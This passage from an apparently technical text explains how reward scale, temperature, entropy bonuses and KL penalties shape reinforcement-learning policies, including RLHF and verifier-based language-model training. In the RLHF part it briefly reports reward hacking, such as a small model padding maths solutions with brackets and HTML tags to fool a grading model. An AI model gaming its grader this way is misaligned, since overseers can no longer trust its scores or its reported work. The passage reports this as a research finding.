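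We can also count complete courses of action. There are eleven, one through path A and ten through path B. When the environment involves no chance and there is no discounting, the agent takes each course with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward divided by τ. At a reward of 1, the course through path A has a probability of 21.4% and each of the other ten has 7.9%. The course with the highest reward is the most probable at every reward scale. The first step seems to go against the rewards only when we add up the ten courses through path B. Whether the agent "prefers" path A therefore depends on whether we compare first steps or whole courses, and an observer who watches only the first step cannot tell that comparing whole courses can give a different answer.

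Increasing the reward scale does not change how the agent chooses between paths with equal reward. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) describes a task with n + 1 such paths, n of which share their first step. The agent takes the remaining path with probability 1/(n + 1), or 9.1% when n = 10, whatever the reward and the temperature. An agent with a huge reward scale therefore behaves almost like a pure maximiser when one option is better, but when options tie it still favours those with more continuations.

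*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a way to remove this leaning in the limit. The agent computes its values at one temperature, σ, and chooses actions at a higher one, τ. As τ and the ratio σ/τ both go to zero, the agent approaches a policy that does not discriminate between optimal actions. In the eleven-path task, the shared first step has an advantage of σ log 10, so the log-odds of choosing it are (σ/τ) log 10. If σ is a tenth of τ, the agent takes the lone path 44% of the time instead of 9%, and this share approaches one half as the ratio falls further. However, the agent no longer follows the best policy for either temperature.

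Entropy can also keep an agent from finishing a task. In a second example from Mohammadpour and colleagues, a state has n actions that lead straight back to it and one that leads out, and every action has the same reward r. Without discounting, the agent leaves with probability 1 − n·exp(r/τ) at each step. With n = 10 and τ = 1, this probability is 93% if r is −5 and 50% if r is −3. If r is −1, the formula gives a negative number and the problem has no finite solution, because each loop adds up to 2.30 in entropy and subtracts only 1 in reward, so the agent does best to loop forever. An agent that maximised reward alone would leave at once in all three cases.

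Mohammadpour and colleagues found the same effect in grids of varying dimension. The agent gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the corner opposite its start, and each added dimension gives it two more possible moves. With τ = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the expected time to reach the goal became very large beyond six dimensions. The step penalty and the temperature stayed the same, so the extra moves outweighed the reward.

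### When precise actions matter

Many control problems have a structure similar to that of the ten continuations. When a car is about to leave the road, only a narrow range of steering angles may save it, but once it has left the road, what the driver does makes little difference. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) argue in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that maximum-entropy agents tend to drift towards states where the choice of action hardly matters.

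In their toy example, an action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes the agent to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state it earns 1 if its next action is within 0.1 of zero and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it does. The agent should go to the good state and then choose an action within 0.1 of zero. But with τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the soft value of going to the good state is −0.603, which is lower than the −0.304 for going to the bad state.

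This is the ten-continuations example again. In the bad state the agent can spread its actions over the whole range without changing its reward. In the good state it can use only a tenth of the range, so its entropy bonus is smaller by τ log 10. If we multiply all the rewards by c and ignore the tiny chance of losing 20, the good state's advantage before discounting is 2c − 2.30, which is negative at c = 1 and positive once c exceeds 1.15. With the rewards doubled, a softmax agent goes to the good state 84% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reversal also occurs at any other temperature if the rewards change in the same proportion, as it must if only the ratio of reward to temperature matters.

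Even with the original rewards, an exact softmax agent would go to the good state 43% of the time, but the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained ended nearly all its runs in the bad state. They used Haarnoja and colleagues' soft actor-critic algorithm with a bell-shaped distribution over actions, and the centre of the distribution settled in the middle of the wrong half. Entropy mildly favoured the bad state, and the restriction to a single bell shape seems to have turned that into an almost complete failure.

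They also prove a general result for tasks with continuous actions. A designer can make the maximum-entropy policy at any state take any form, including the worst possible one, by inserting extra states after that state. Each inserted state has one range of actions that leads back to the original task and another that leads to a dead end. The designer can give the inserted state any soft value by adjusting the widths of these ranges and the reward at the dead end. With suitable rewards, the insertions do not change the best policy for a pure maximiser.

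The theorem concerns a task built for a given temperature. It doesn't imply that a single task misleads the agent at every temperature, since in a task with finitely many states and actions, large enough rewards make clearly inferior actions as rare as we like. It also doesn't establish how often tasks mislead the agent when nobody has designed them to.

Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that they ran without an entropy bonus. They trained each algorithm five times per task. PPO did better on three tasks that demand precise control: steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each of its four rotors, and controlling the eight joints of a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic learned to fly the quadrotor when the researchers simplified it so that the agent controlled only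 total thrust and pitch. On three other tasks, soft actor-critic did clearly better than PPO. In one of these, the agent must get round a wall, and PPO got stuck in front of it because moving straight towards the goal earns an immediate reward.

The two algorithms differ in much besides entropy, such as whether they reuse old data, so this comparison can't settle the cause. Two further tests by Zhang and colleagues are more informative. While training soft actor-critic, they trained a second value network on the same data without the entropy. At one moment when the vehicle was about to leave its track, the soft values were highest for an action that took it further off. The plain values were highest in a small region of actions that steered it back and braked, and PPO had learned an action from this region. They then changed soft actor-critic to use the plain values wherever the two sets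 differed a lot. This corrected most of the bad behaviour on the vehicle and the quadrotor. Since everything else in the algorithm stayed the same, this is fairly good evidence that entropy in the values caused the failures. Training the original algorithm with larger rewards would test more directly whether scale alone can cure them.

The same distortion sometimes helped. On a task where a one-legged robot learns to hop, entropy in the soft values led the agent to lean riskily far forward at a stage of training when the plain values favoured a steadier pose. The agent could recover and learn from the result, and the risky move later led to higher rewards.

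### The reward-scale experiment with soft actor-critic

In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on Ant-v1, a simulated four-legged robot, with the rewards multiplied by different constants. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to make use of the reward signal. With large rewards, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor local optima. An intermediate scale gave the fastest learning and the best final performance. They reported that the reward scale was the only setting they needed to tune. They used 5 for the ant and three other simulated robots, and 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid.

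The two failures have different causes. With small rewards, the best policy for the objective is itself near-random, so more training would not help. With large rewards, the best policy for the objective is close to the ordinary best policy, but the agent stops exploring too soon to find it. Only the first failure illustrates the theory of this section, because the second arises from the learning process, as do the unstable updates that large rewards can cause in an ordinary agent.

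The trained policy is random, but when they measured its performance, they replaced each random action with the mean of the policy's distribution, which usually earned a higher return. This removes the noise from the behaviour. In a one-step choice between two options, the equivalent is to always take the more probable one. The reward scale then no longer shows in behaviour, because an agent with rewards of 1 and 0 and an agent with rewards of 5 and 0 both always take the better option.

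When a task takes several steps, removing the noise from an agent's actions after training doesn't undo the effect of reward scale, because the values that determine the most probable action still include entropy. In the two-path example, the more probable first step is path B when the reward for path A is 1, and path A when it is 5. An evaluator who saw only the noiseless agents would see one always take path B and the other always take path A, and might suppose that they had different goals.

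The right reward scale varied from task to task, and Haarnoja and colleagues soon switched to adjusting the temperature automatically during training. Others lower it on a schedule, which amounts to gradually raising the reward scale. Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, derive a schedule that lowers the temperature slowly while the agent's rewards fluctuate a lot and faster once they settle. On a simulated humanoid, it did better than the standard automatic adjustment, which lowered the temperature so fast at first that it later had to raise it again. The temperature changes during such a run while the reward function stays the same, so we have to specify the point in training when we ascribe a reward-to-noise ratio to the agent.

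### Listing an option twice

The entropy of a policy also depends on how the designer describes the options. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 at τ = 1, and the designer lists the zero-reward option twice, for instance as two buttons that do the same thing. The agent takes the better option with probability e/(e + 2), or 57.6%, instead of 73.1%. Listing the option twice has the same effect as adding τ log 2 to its reward, so the designer would have to raise the better reward from 1 to 1.69 to get back to 73.1%.

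Choice modellers know this as the red bus/blue bus problem. If commuters are evenly split between car and bus, and the bus company paints half its buses blue, a logit model that treats the colours as separate options predicts that only a third of commuters will go by car, though real commuters would ignore the paint. The modeller's mistake is to assume independent errors, since whatever makes someone favour a red bus on a given morning makes them favour a blue one too. The logit model is correct for a maximum-entropy agent, which really does take the better option less often because its objective rewards it for using both buttons. An observer who knows that τ is 1 but doesn't know about the second button will infer a reward gap of 0.31 instead of 1.

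In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) propose rewarding the agent for the entropy of the next state instead of the entropy of its action. In a deterministic environment, this means adding the probabilities of all actions that lead to the same state before taking the logarithm. The two buttons then count as one, and the agent returns to 73.1%. Baram et al. report that merging redundant actions is effective in a four-room building, where the agent has many copies of the action "right" but its goal is at the top left, and also on video games and simulated robots.

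This works as long as everyone agrees on what counts as the same state. If the state includes the colour of the last button pressed, the two buttons lead to different states and the extra entropy returns. The designer's list of states then matters the way the list of actions did before.

Mohammadpour and colleagues instead divide the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions, so that the largest possible entropy bonus is the same in every state. This reduces the dependence on the list of actions but does not fully remove it. If the temperature is 1 with two buttons, their rule lowers it to 0.63 with three, and the agent takes the better option 70.9% of the time. In the task with n + 1 equally good paths, the agent takes the lone path with probability 1/3 for any n greater than 1, so it still favours the choice that leads to several paths, but adding more paths does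 not strengthen that preference.

This matters in practice in a drug-design task, where an agent builds a molecule by attaching fragments and the number of possible attachments depends on the molecule so far. Earlier researchers had left maximum-entropy learning out of their comparison on this task because they found it too unstable and biased towards larger molecules, although the reward did not explicitly favour size. Mohammadpour and colleagues attribute the bias to the entropy bonus, which encourages the agent to pass through states with many possible actions. With their adjusted temperature, the median reward was higher than with the ordinary version throughout training, and the agent found many different high-reward molecules.

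### Time steps and coordinates

The designer of a robot simulation has to decide how often the robot chooses an action. According to *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021), the steps in one standard collection of tasks last from 0.008 seconds for the hopping robot (125 choices per second) to 0.05 seconds for a double pendulum (20 choices per second). An agent with two equally good options at each step would collect about 87 nats of entropy per second at the faster rate and about 14 at the slower rate.

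Rewards don't have to grow in this way. To make results comparable across step lengths, *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) multiplies each reward by the length of the step, unless the task already does so, which keeps the reward per second constant. If τ stays fixed, entropy then matters more relative to reward as steps get shorter. An action that lasts eight milliseconds makes little difference to the return, so the gap between the Q-values is small compared with τ and the agent acts almost at random.

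A designer can restore the balance by reducing τ in proportion to the step. The behaviour still depends on step length, because noise averages out over many short steps. Suppose an agent takes the better of two options 73.1% of the time at each step, independently of its earlier choices. With 20 steps in a second, the share of steps on which it takes the better option typically varies by about 10 percentage points from one second to the next, and with 125 steps by about 4.

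When actions are continuous, as they are for most robots, entropy also depends on the unit of measurement. It is then defined by an integral over a probability density instead of a sum, and it can be negative. If an acceleration is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1 metre per second squared, its entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Mohammadpour and colleagues suggest converting the acceleration to feet per minute squared. The same range then runs from about −11,800 to 11,800, and the entropy is 10.07 nats. The entropy has risen by 9.4 nats, although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed.

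If the agent has the same range of actions in every state, the conversion acts like the constant that a designer adds to every reward in the maze. It does no harm unless the task can end early, in which case the extra 9.4τ per step may well keep the agent from ever going to the exit.

Nonlinear changes of coordinates cause trouble even without an exit. Soft actor-critic draws a number u from a normal distribution and applies the function tanh to keep the action between −1 and 1, within the limits of the robot's motors. Haarnoja and colleagues calculate the entropy of the squeezed action, which requires a correction that depends on u. If they had used the entropy of u instead, an agent with no rewards would spread u as widely as it could, and nearly all its actions would end up close to −1 or 1. With the entropy of the squeezed action, the ideal agent without rewards spreads its actions evenly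 over the range. Both agents are as random as possible in the coordinate used to measure their entropy. For an agent with rewards, the choice of coordinate determines which departures from randomness reduce entropy.

### Replacing entropy with a reference

A KL penalty makes the choice of what counts as random explicit. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) defines the return as the sum of rewards minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy at each step. If q(a) is the reference probability of an action, the derivation at the start of this section goes through with q(a)·exp(r(a)/τ) in place of exp(r(a)/τ), and the best policy for one choice is

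π(a) = q(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ_b q(b) exp(r(b)/τ)

Take the agent with one good button and two identical bad ones again. If the reference gives each button a third, the agent takes the good one 57.6% of the time, as with an entropy bonus. Suppose instead that the reference gives one half to the good button and splits the other half between the duplicates, a quarter each. The probability of the good button is then

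½e / (½e + ¼ + ¼) = e / (e + 1) = 73.1%

This is the same as before the duplicate appeared, and it stays the same however many copies the designer adds, as long as they share the same half. A KL penalty also solves the problem of units, because converting the actions to different units multiplies the agent's density and the reference density by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. It doesn't by itself solve the problem of time steps, since each extra step can add another penalty.

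The KL penalty also changes the result of the two-path example, even when the reference is uniform in every state. A penalty with a uniform reference is equivalent to an entropy bonus only if every state has the same number of options, but path A leads to a state with one option and path B to a state with ten. Choosing evenly among the ten options incurs no penalty and earns no bonus, so the continuation after either path is worth zero, and the agent takes path A 73.1% of the time.

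In the toy example from Zhang and colleagues, however, a uniform reference changes nothing, because the range of actions is the same in every state and so the KL penalty and the entropy bonus differ only by a constant. The agent still has to give up nine tenths of the range to act precisely in the good state, and it goes there only 43% of the time. A reference concentrated on actions near zero would almost remove the penalty for acting precisely in the good state. The same rewards and temperature can therefore lead to different choices under different references, so we need to know both the reference and τ to infer the size of a reward from such an agent's behaviour.

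## Reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty

In language-model training with a KL penalty, the reference model already writes fluent text and gives some answers much higher probability than others. The trained model may therefore choose a lower-reward answer most of the time, even when the reward for another answer is large. In this setting, the reward's unit comes from how often human labellers disagree.

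### From human comparisons to a trained model

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) summarises the usual pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. First, the developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on good example answers. Second, this supervised model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, human labellers pick the better answer in each pair, and the developer uses their picks to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a numerical score. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The supervised model usually serves as the reference model for the KL penalty.

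The penalty exists because the reward model has learned only from answers like those the supervised model writes. It may give high scores to bad answers of other kinds, and a language model trained against it for long enough tends to learn to write them. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that learned to fill its maths solutions with unnecessary brackets and new HTML tags, because these caused the language model grading the solutions to misjudge them.

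A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but we can treat a complete answer as a single action whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The prompt is then the state, and the formulas for a single choice apply to each prompt separately.

### The optimal policy

For a given prompt, let q(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y and r(y) its reward. The optimal policy is the one from the end of the previous section, with complete answers as the options:

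π*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ q(y′) exp(r(y′)/τ)

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the formula from how the objective changes when one answer becomes slightly more probable. Raising the probability of y increases the expected reward at the rate r(y) and the penalty at the rate τ log [π(y)/q(y)] + τ. The added probability has to come from other answers, and at the optimum no such transfer improves the objective, so the reward rate minus the penalty rate is the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the formula, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had under the reference, and an answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however large its reward.

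### Shift from the reference and final odds

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives

log [π*(a) / π*(b)] = log [q(a) / q(b)] + (r(a) − r(b)) / τ

The left side is the final log-odds, which describe what the trained model does. The last term is the reward-to-noise ratio, which measures how far the reward has moved the model from its reference. With an entropy bonus and a single choice the two were equal, but here they can have opposite signs.

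Suppose the reference model gives the first of two answers 90% of the time and the second 10%, and the second has the higher reward by 2τ. The reward multiplies the odds of the second answer by e², or about 7.39, which raises them from 0.11 to about 0.82. The trained model therefore gives the second answer only 45% of the time, even though it has the higher reward.

| Reference's share for the second answer | Share if its reward is higher by 2τ | Reward advantage needed for 50% |
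|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 45.1% | 2.20τ |
| 1% | 6.9% | 4.60τ |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.91τ |

The reward is equally strong in every row, but a reader couldn't tell that from the middle column alone. Reward scale can also change which answer is more common. If the rewards in the 90/10 case double while τ stays fixed, the second answer's share rises from 45.1% to 85.8%, so even an evaluator who records only the model's most probable answer will see the change.

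We could also count the reference as part of the reward without changing the behaviour. An agent with an entropy bonus and a reward of r(y) + τ log q(y) has exactly the same policy. For that agent, the second answer in the 90/10 case is worth 0.2τ less than the first, so the agent chooses the first more often.

The same final odds can also result from very different rewards relative to τ. In many maths and programming tasks, an automatic verifier gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out which τ leads to 90% correct answers. If the reference is right 10% of the time, τ has to be about 0.23, and if it is right half the time, about 0.45. A reference that is already right 90% of the time needs no reward. All three models end up equally accurate, with reward-to-noise ratios of 4.4, 2.2 and 0. Because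 the same τ has different effects on different starting models, Dymetman recommends that developers specify the accuracy they want and calculate τ from it. This requires an estimate of the reference's accuracy, which they can get by running the verifier on a batch of its answers.

### Disagreement among labellers sets the unit

Unlike a verifier's arbitrary 1 and 0, a reward model's scores have a meaningful scale. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, the logit rule for pairs, and fix its temperature at 1. If 75% of labellers pick a over b, the odds are 3 to 1 and the reward gap is ln 3, or 1.10. A gap of 1 means that 73.1% pick a, the same figure as in earlier sections. One unit of reward therefore corresponds to a fixed level of disagreement among labellers. This holds only for differences between answers to the same prompt, since labellers never compare answers to different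 prompts.

The developer then chooses a second temperature, the weight τ of the KL penalty. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, the trained model's odds of producing one over the other are the labellers' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/τ.

| Labellers who pick the better answer | Reward gap | Model at τ = 1 | Model at τ = 0.5 | Model at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
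| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 90% | 99.998% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.9999% |

At τ = 1 the model reproduces the labellers' split. Developers normally choose much smaller values. Ackermann and colleagues tried weights from 0.03 to 0.08 when they trained a billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. At 0.06, the formula turns a 75% majority into odds of about 90 million to one, and even a 55% majority into a probability of 96.6%. These near-certainties come from the ratio between the labellers' noise and a weight that the developer picked because it worked well, so they don't mean that the evidence for the better answer is any stronger than the labellers' votes suggest.

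Since the labellers' noise sets the unit, more careful labelling makes the rewards larger. If the panel that split 75 to 25 is replaced by people with the same standards but half as much noise, they will pick the better answer 90% of the time, and the reward gap will double to 2.20. A model trained on their labels at τ = 1 will then give the better answer 90% of the time instead of 75%, even though both panels hold the same opinion of the two answers.

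A 75% share can also arise without carelessness, if a quarter of the labellers consistently want the other answer. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases alike. In the second case, a model trained at τ = 0.1 almost never gives the answer those labellers want.

### When all labellers agree

A 90% majority for a over b implies a reward gap r(a) − r(b) of 2.20, a 99% majority 4.60 and a 99.9% majority 6.91. If the preference is unanimous, the gap has no finite value. In 2023, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues objected that the KL penalty then fails to keep the model near the reference. As the gap grows without limit, the probability of b goes to zero at any fixed τ, even if b was a thousand times more likely than a under the reference.

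This can happen even when people in the wider population disagree. If 75% of people would pick a and the developer asks three of them, all three will pick a 42% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum pointed out that most preference data sets contain only one comparison per pair, so nearly every pair has unanimous labels.

Reward models nevertheless produce finite scores. One reason is that a network can't set the gap for each pair independently. It has to score similar answers similarly, and the picks for similar pairs conflict. Developers also stop training early. Ackermann and colleagues trained their reward model for summaries in a single pass over 278,496 pairs, and used weight decay, which pulls the network's parameters towards zero. These choices keep the gaps from overwhelming the KL penalty, but they also mean that the size of a large gap depends partly on how long the developer trained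 the reward model.

Azar and colleagues' remedy is to replace the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a labeller prefers an answer to a rival, which can't exceed 1. Suppose there are two answers, the rival is equally likely to be either, and an answer beats itself half the time. An answer that everyone prefers then scores 0.75 and the other 0.25, a gap of 0.5. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the preferred one 62.2% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. With a 75% majority, the gap is 0.25 and the shares are 56.2% and 92.4%. In this set-up, the penalty always keeps the log-odds within 1/(2τ) of the reference.

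The change also alters what counts as a strong preference. Going from an even split to a 75% majority now adds as much to the gap as going from 75% to complete agreement, whereas under Bradley–Terry the second step is infinitely larger. Neither scale is the true one, because the labellers' choices determine only how often one answer beats another, and the developer decides how to turn that frequency into a reward.

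### What the trained model's probabilities reveal

An observer who has both the trained model and the reference can run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = τ log [π*(y) / q(y)] + τ log Z

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues based a training method on this expression, the implicit reward. In the 90/10 case, the second answer's probability rises from 10% to 45.1%, a log-ratio of 1.51, and the first's falls from 90% to 54.9%, a log-ratio of −0.49. The difference is 2, so the observer correctly infers that the second answer's reward is higher by 2τ.

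As with any softmax agent, the observer can't determine τ from the probabilities. The term τ log Z is also unknown, and it differs from prompt to prompt. If both answers to one prompt had rewards 10τ higher, Z would grow to match and the probabilities would stay the same. The observer can therefore tell that the reward gap between two answers to one prompt is twice the gap between two answers to another, but can't tell which prompt's best answer has the higher reward.

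Without the reference, the final probabilities give no information about the reward beyond what the observer assumes. Any reward could have produced them, given a reference proportional to π*(y)·exp(−r(y)/τ). Suppose the reward favours the second answer by 2τ, but the final probabilities are 54.9% for the first and 45.1% for the second. An observer who assumes that the reference was even will wrongly infer that the reward favours the first answer by 0.2τ. The right reference is the model immediately before reinforcement learning, so the original pretrained model isn't enough if the developer fine-tuned it in between.

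Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the implicit reward to avoid training a reward model. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) explain in *EXACT* how this works. The developer puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, and τ log Z cancels because the two answers share a prompt. The result depends only on the language model and the reference, so the developer can fit the language model directly to the labellers' picks. Azar and colleagues noted that skipping the reward model also removes the protection that a loosely fitted one gives. If a pair has one label, the fit keeps improving as the log-odds move further from the reference. Azar and colleagues' version instead trains the shift in log-odds for each labelled pair towards 1/(2τ), and a larger shift makes the fit worse.

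The formula gives an implicit reward for any two models that can produce the same answers, even if nobody trained either one to maximise anything. Yu and colleagues, for example, leave a model's parameters alone and add a line such as "Attributes: Direct, Concise" to the user's prompt. They treat the model with the extra line as the trained policy and the same model without it as the reference, then look for the attributes that best fit the answers a particular user liked. This is a sensible way to score prompts, but the extra line has an implicit reward only in the sense that the two sets of probabilities differ. Computing an implicit reward describes how a model's behaviour changed. To conclude that training really used this reward, an observer also needs to know that training included a KL penalty and came close to its optimum.

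### Moving the reference

Developers can replace the reference during training. In a reference reset, they make the current model the new reference and carry on, so the penalty starts again from zero. If the first round reaches its optimum, the model's probabilities are proportional to q(y)·exp(r(y)/τ). The second round multiplies them by exp(r(y)/τ) again. After k rounds,

π_k(y) ∝ q(y) exp(k·r(y)/τ)

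which is the optimum of a single round at temperature τ/k. In the 90/10 case, the second answer's share goes from 10% to 45.1% after one round, 85.8% after two and 97.8% after three. An observer who compares the third model with the second will infer a reward gap of 2τ, and one who compares it with the original will infer 6τ. Both have calculated correctly, so a reward-to-noise ratio for such a model needs a statement of which reference it refers to.

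Ackermann and colleagues derive this equivalence, as do Song and Zhu (2026) in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*. Song and Zhu write the penalty as the KL weight divided by the reward scale, which is τ/c here. This makes it easy to see that k rounds are also equivalent to one round with all rewards multiplied by k.

To test the equivalence, Ackermann and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human labellers of the Reddit summaries. It labelled the training pairs and provided the true scores for the final results, which they could compare with the trained reward model's scores. One run had a fixed reference and a KL weight of 0.06. The other had a weight of 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, so it should match the first run after about five rounds. At around that stage, the trained reward model gave the two runs roughly similar scores, but the gold model gave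 the run with resets much higher scores.

The formula can't explain this, because two runs at the same optimum would have the same policy and so the same gold score. At least one of the runs must not have been at that optimum. Lowering the weight in the run with a fixed reference didn't close the gap. Lowering it in steps, to τ/2 in the second round, τ/3 in the third and so on, helped but didn't close it either. With tuned weights, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1% for the billion-parameter model. They also helped two of the three other models, while the last stayed at about 82%.

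Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the late part of each round, when the reward has levelled off but the model keeps moving towards settings where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. In a run with resets, the size of the updates, the reward's sensitivity to small parameter changes and the reward model's errors all fell together in each round. This fits their account, though it doesn't show which of the three caused the others to fall.

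### Where trained models depart from the formula

Fan points out that common algorithms maximise substitutes that only approximate the KL-penalised objective, and that they run for a limited time. Song and Zhu measured how much this matters in two small tasks, where a nine-billion-parameter language model picks the next step from a short list. In one task it orders eight safety tests, and in the other twelve checkpoints of a physics problem. Each step has a fixed reward that isn't given in the prompt. They trained the model for eight rounds, with a reset after each, and estimated its probabilities from 4,096 samples at every step.

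If the formula holds at some temperature, the KL divergences in each direction between two rounds sum to the difference in 1/τ times the difference in average reward. Song and Zhu measured the divergences and rewards, then solved for the temperature that the model's behaviour reflected. This temperature was 3.04 times the nominal one in the first task and 3.45 times in the second, so the model had moved only about a third as far from its reference as the formula predicts at the nominal temperature.

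In the first task, the nominal temperature after eight rounds was 0.375/8, or 0.047, and the effective temperature was 0.14. With an even reference, a reward gap of 0.2 would give the better step a 98.6% share at the nominal temperature, but it gives 80.3% at the effective one. An observer who took τ from the developer's settings would infer from the 80.3% share a gap of only 0.07.

With a penalty of 1.5 or more in each round, the effective temperature was close to the nominal one. Song and Zhu attribute the shortfall at lighter penalties to the limited number of updates and samples, which seems plausible because a lighter penalty puts the optimum further from the original model. Once they allowed for this single factor, the formula predicted fairly well how each probability would change from the original model, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89. The formula's shape was therefore roughly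 right in these two tasks, although its temperature was wrong.

Dymetman describes a departure that also affects the shape of the distribution. When a verifier gives every correct answer a reward of 1, the formula keeps correct answers in the same proportions as under the reference. If the reference gives three correct answers 10%, 22% and 18% of the time, their shares approach 20%, 44% and 36% as τ goes to zero, and the share of incorrect answers approaches zero. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model.

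A network may be unable to represent this distribution, because its probability for each token would have to take into account every way the rest of the answer could go wrong. At best, training then finds the highest-scoring policy the network can represent. Dymetman compares two candidates for the three-answer case. The first is nearly the filtered model but is wrong 7% of the time. The second is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of the time and the other two 5% each. The second earns 0.05 more reward, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.78 nats larger. It therefore scores higher when τ is below about 0.064, although it has lost most of the reference's variety.

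Dymetman also trained a tiny model to show the effect. Its answers consist of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and an answer is correct if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible answers are correct, and the reference model gives a correct answer about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so its choice of the third symbol can't depend directly on the first. At τ = 0.2 it gave 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, since it can produce these by repeating the previous symbol. At τ = 0.1 it gave 000 in 97% of cases. The filtered model would give the six correct answers with a different middle symbol about half the time.

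Inferring rewards from this model's probabilities gives badly wrong results. At τ = 0.1 the odds of 000 against 111 were at least 190 to 1, although the reference was only mildly uneven. The implicit reward would therefore be much higher for 000, even though both answers earned exactly 1.

When Dymetman gave the model access to both earlier symbols, it could represent the filtered model, but it still collapsed when trained at a low temperature. Accuracy improves so steeply at first that the model concentrates on a few answers before it gets near the optimum. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate temperature largely prevented this. We can't judge from a toy example with 27 possible answers how severe the effect is in a real language model. But Dymetman cites several studies of larger models in which training with verifiers raised the accuracy of single answers but lowered the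 chance that at least one of many attempts was correct, sometimes below that of the reference model.

### Training without a KL term

Some developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, have dropped the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. The penalty slows learning, and it is less needed when a rule checks the final answer, because such a rule is harder to exploit than a reward model.

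Ackermann and colleagues' results on school-level maths problems support this distinction. When a rule checked the answers, a model with half a billion parameters reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one. A model three times as large reached about 73% without and 72% with. They hadn't tuned the penalty's weight, so it may have been too large for the smaller model. When another language model graded the answers, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with one.

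In all four comparisons, a different penalty gave the best results. It applies to the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the model's parameters. Tripling all rewards triples the expected reward but multiplies the squared gradient by nine, so this penalty becomes relatively heavier, whereas a KL penalty becomes relatively lighter.

An entropy bonus is a poor substitute for the reference. Çağatan and Akgün tried one on the Reddit summaries with models of three sizes. At a learning rate where the KL penalty worked well, all three overoptimised the reward model's scores, whatever the weight of the bonus. At lower learning rates, the middle-sized model still did no better than before reinforcement learning. The smallest improved, but by about as much as it did with no bonus. They ran each setting once, so the odd result for the middle size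 may be chance. The overall failure makes sense because an entropy bonus treats all strings of text as equally good starting points. If one string in a million made sense, sensible text would need a reward advantage of 13.8τ to make up half of the output. The real proportion of sensible strings is far smaller, so the advantage would have to be larger.

Without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, the training objective is only to maximise expected reward, so the reward scale no longer affects which policies are best. Dymetman notes that when the reward comes from a verifier, every policy that is always correct is equally good, whether it repeats one correct answer or keeps all the variety of the original model. The objective no longer favours the policy closest to the original.

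The original model still matters as the starting point, because training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. A correct answer that it almost never gives will rarely earn a reward. The length of training also partly takes the place of τ. Suppose an idealised update multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(ηr(y)) and renormalises, where η is the step size. After n updates the probabilities are proportional to q(y)·exp(nηr(y)), which is the optimum under a KL penalty with τ = 1/(nη). Stopping after 1,000 updates instead of 2,000 then has the same effect as halving all the rewards.

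Real training follows this only loosely. Ackermann and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Without a KL penalty, this division mostly cancels the effect of multiplying all rewards by ten, but not the effect of doubling the number of updates. The model's probabilities can therefore depend strongly on when the developer stopped training and hardly at all on the reward scale.

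## Fixed prices, fixed budgets and normalised rewards

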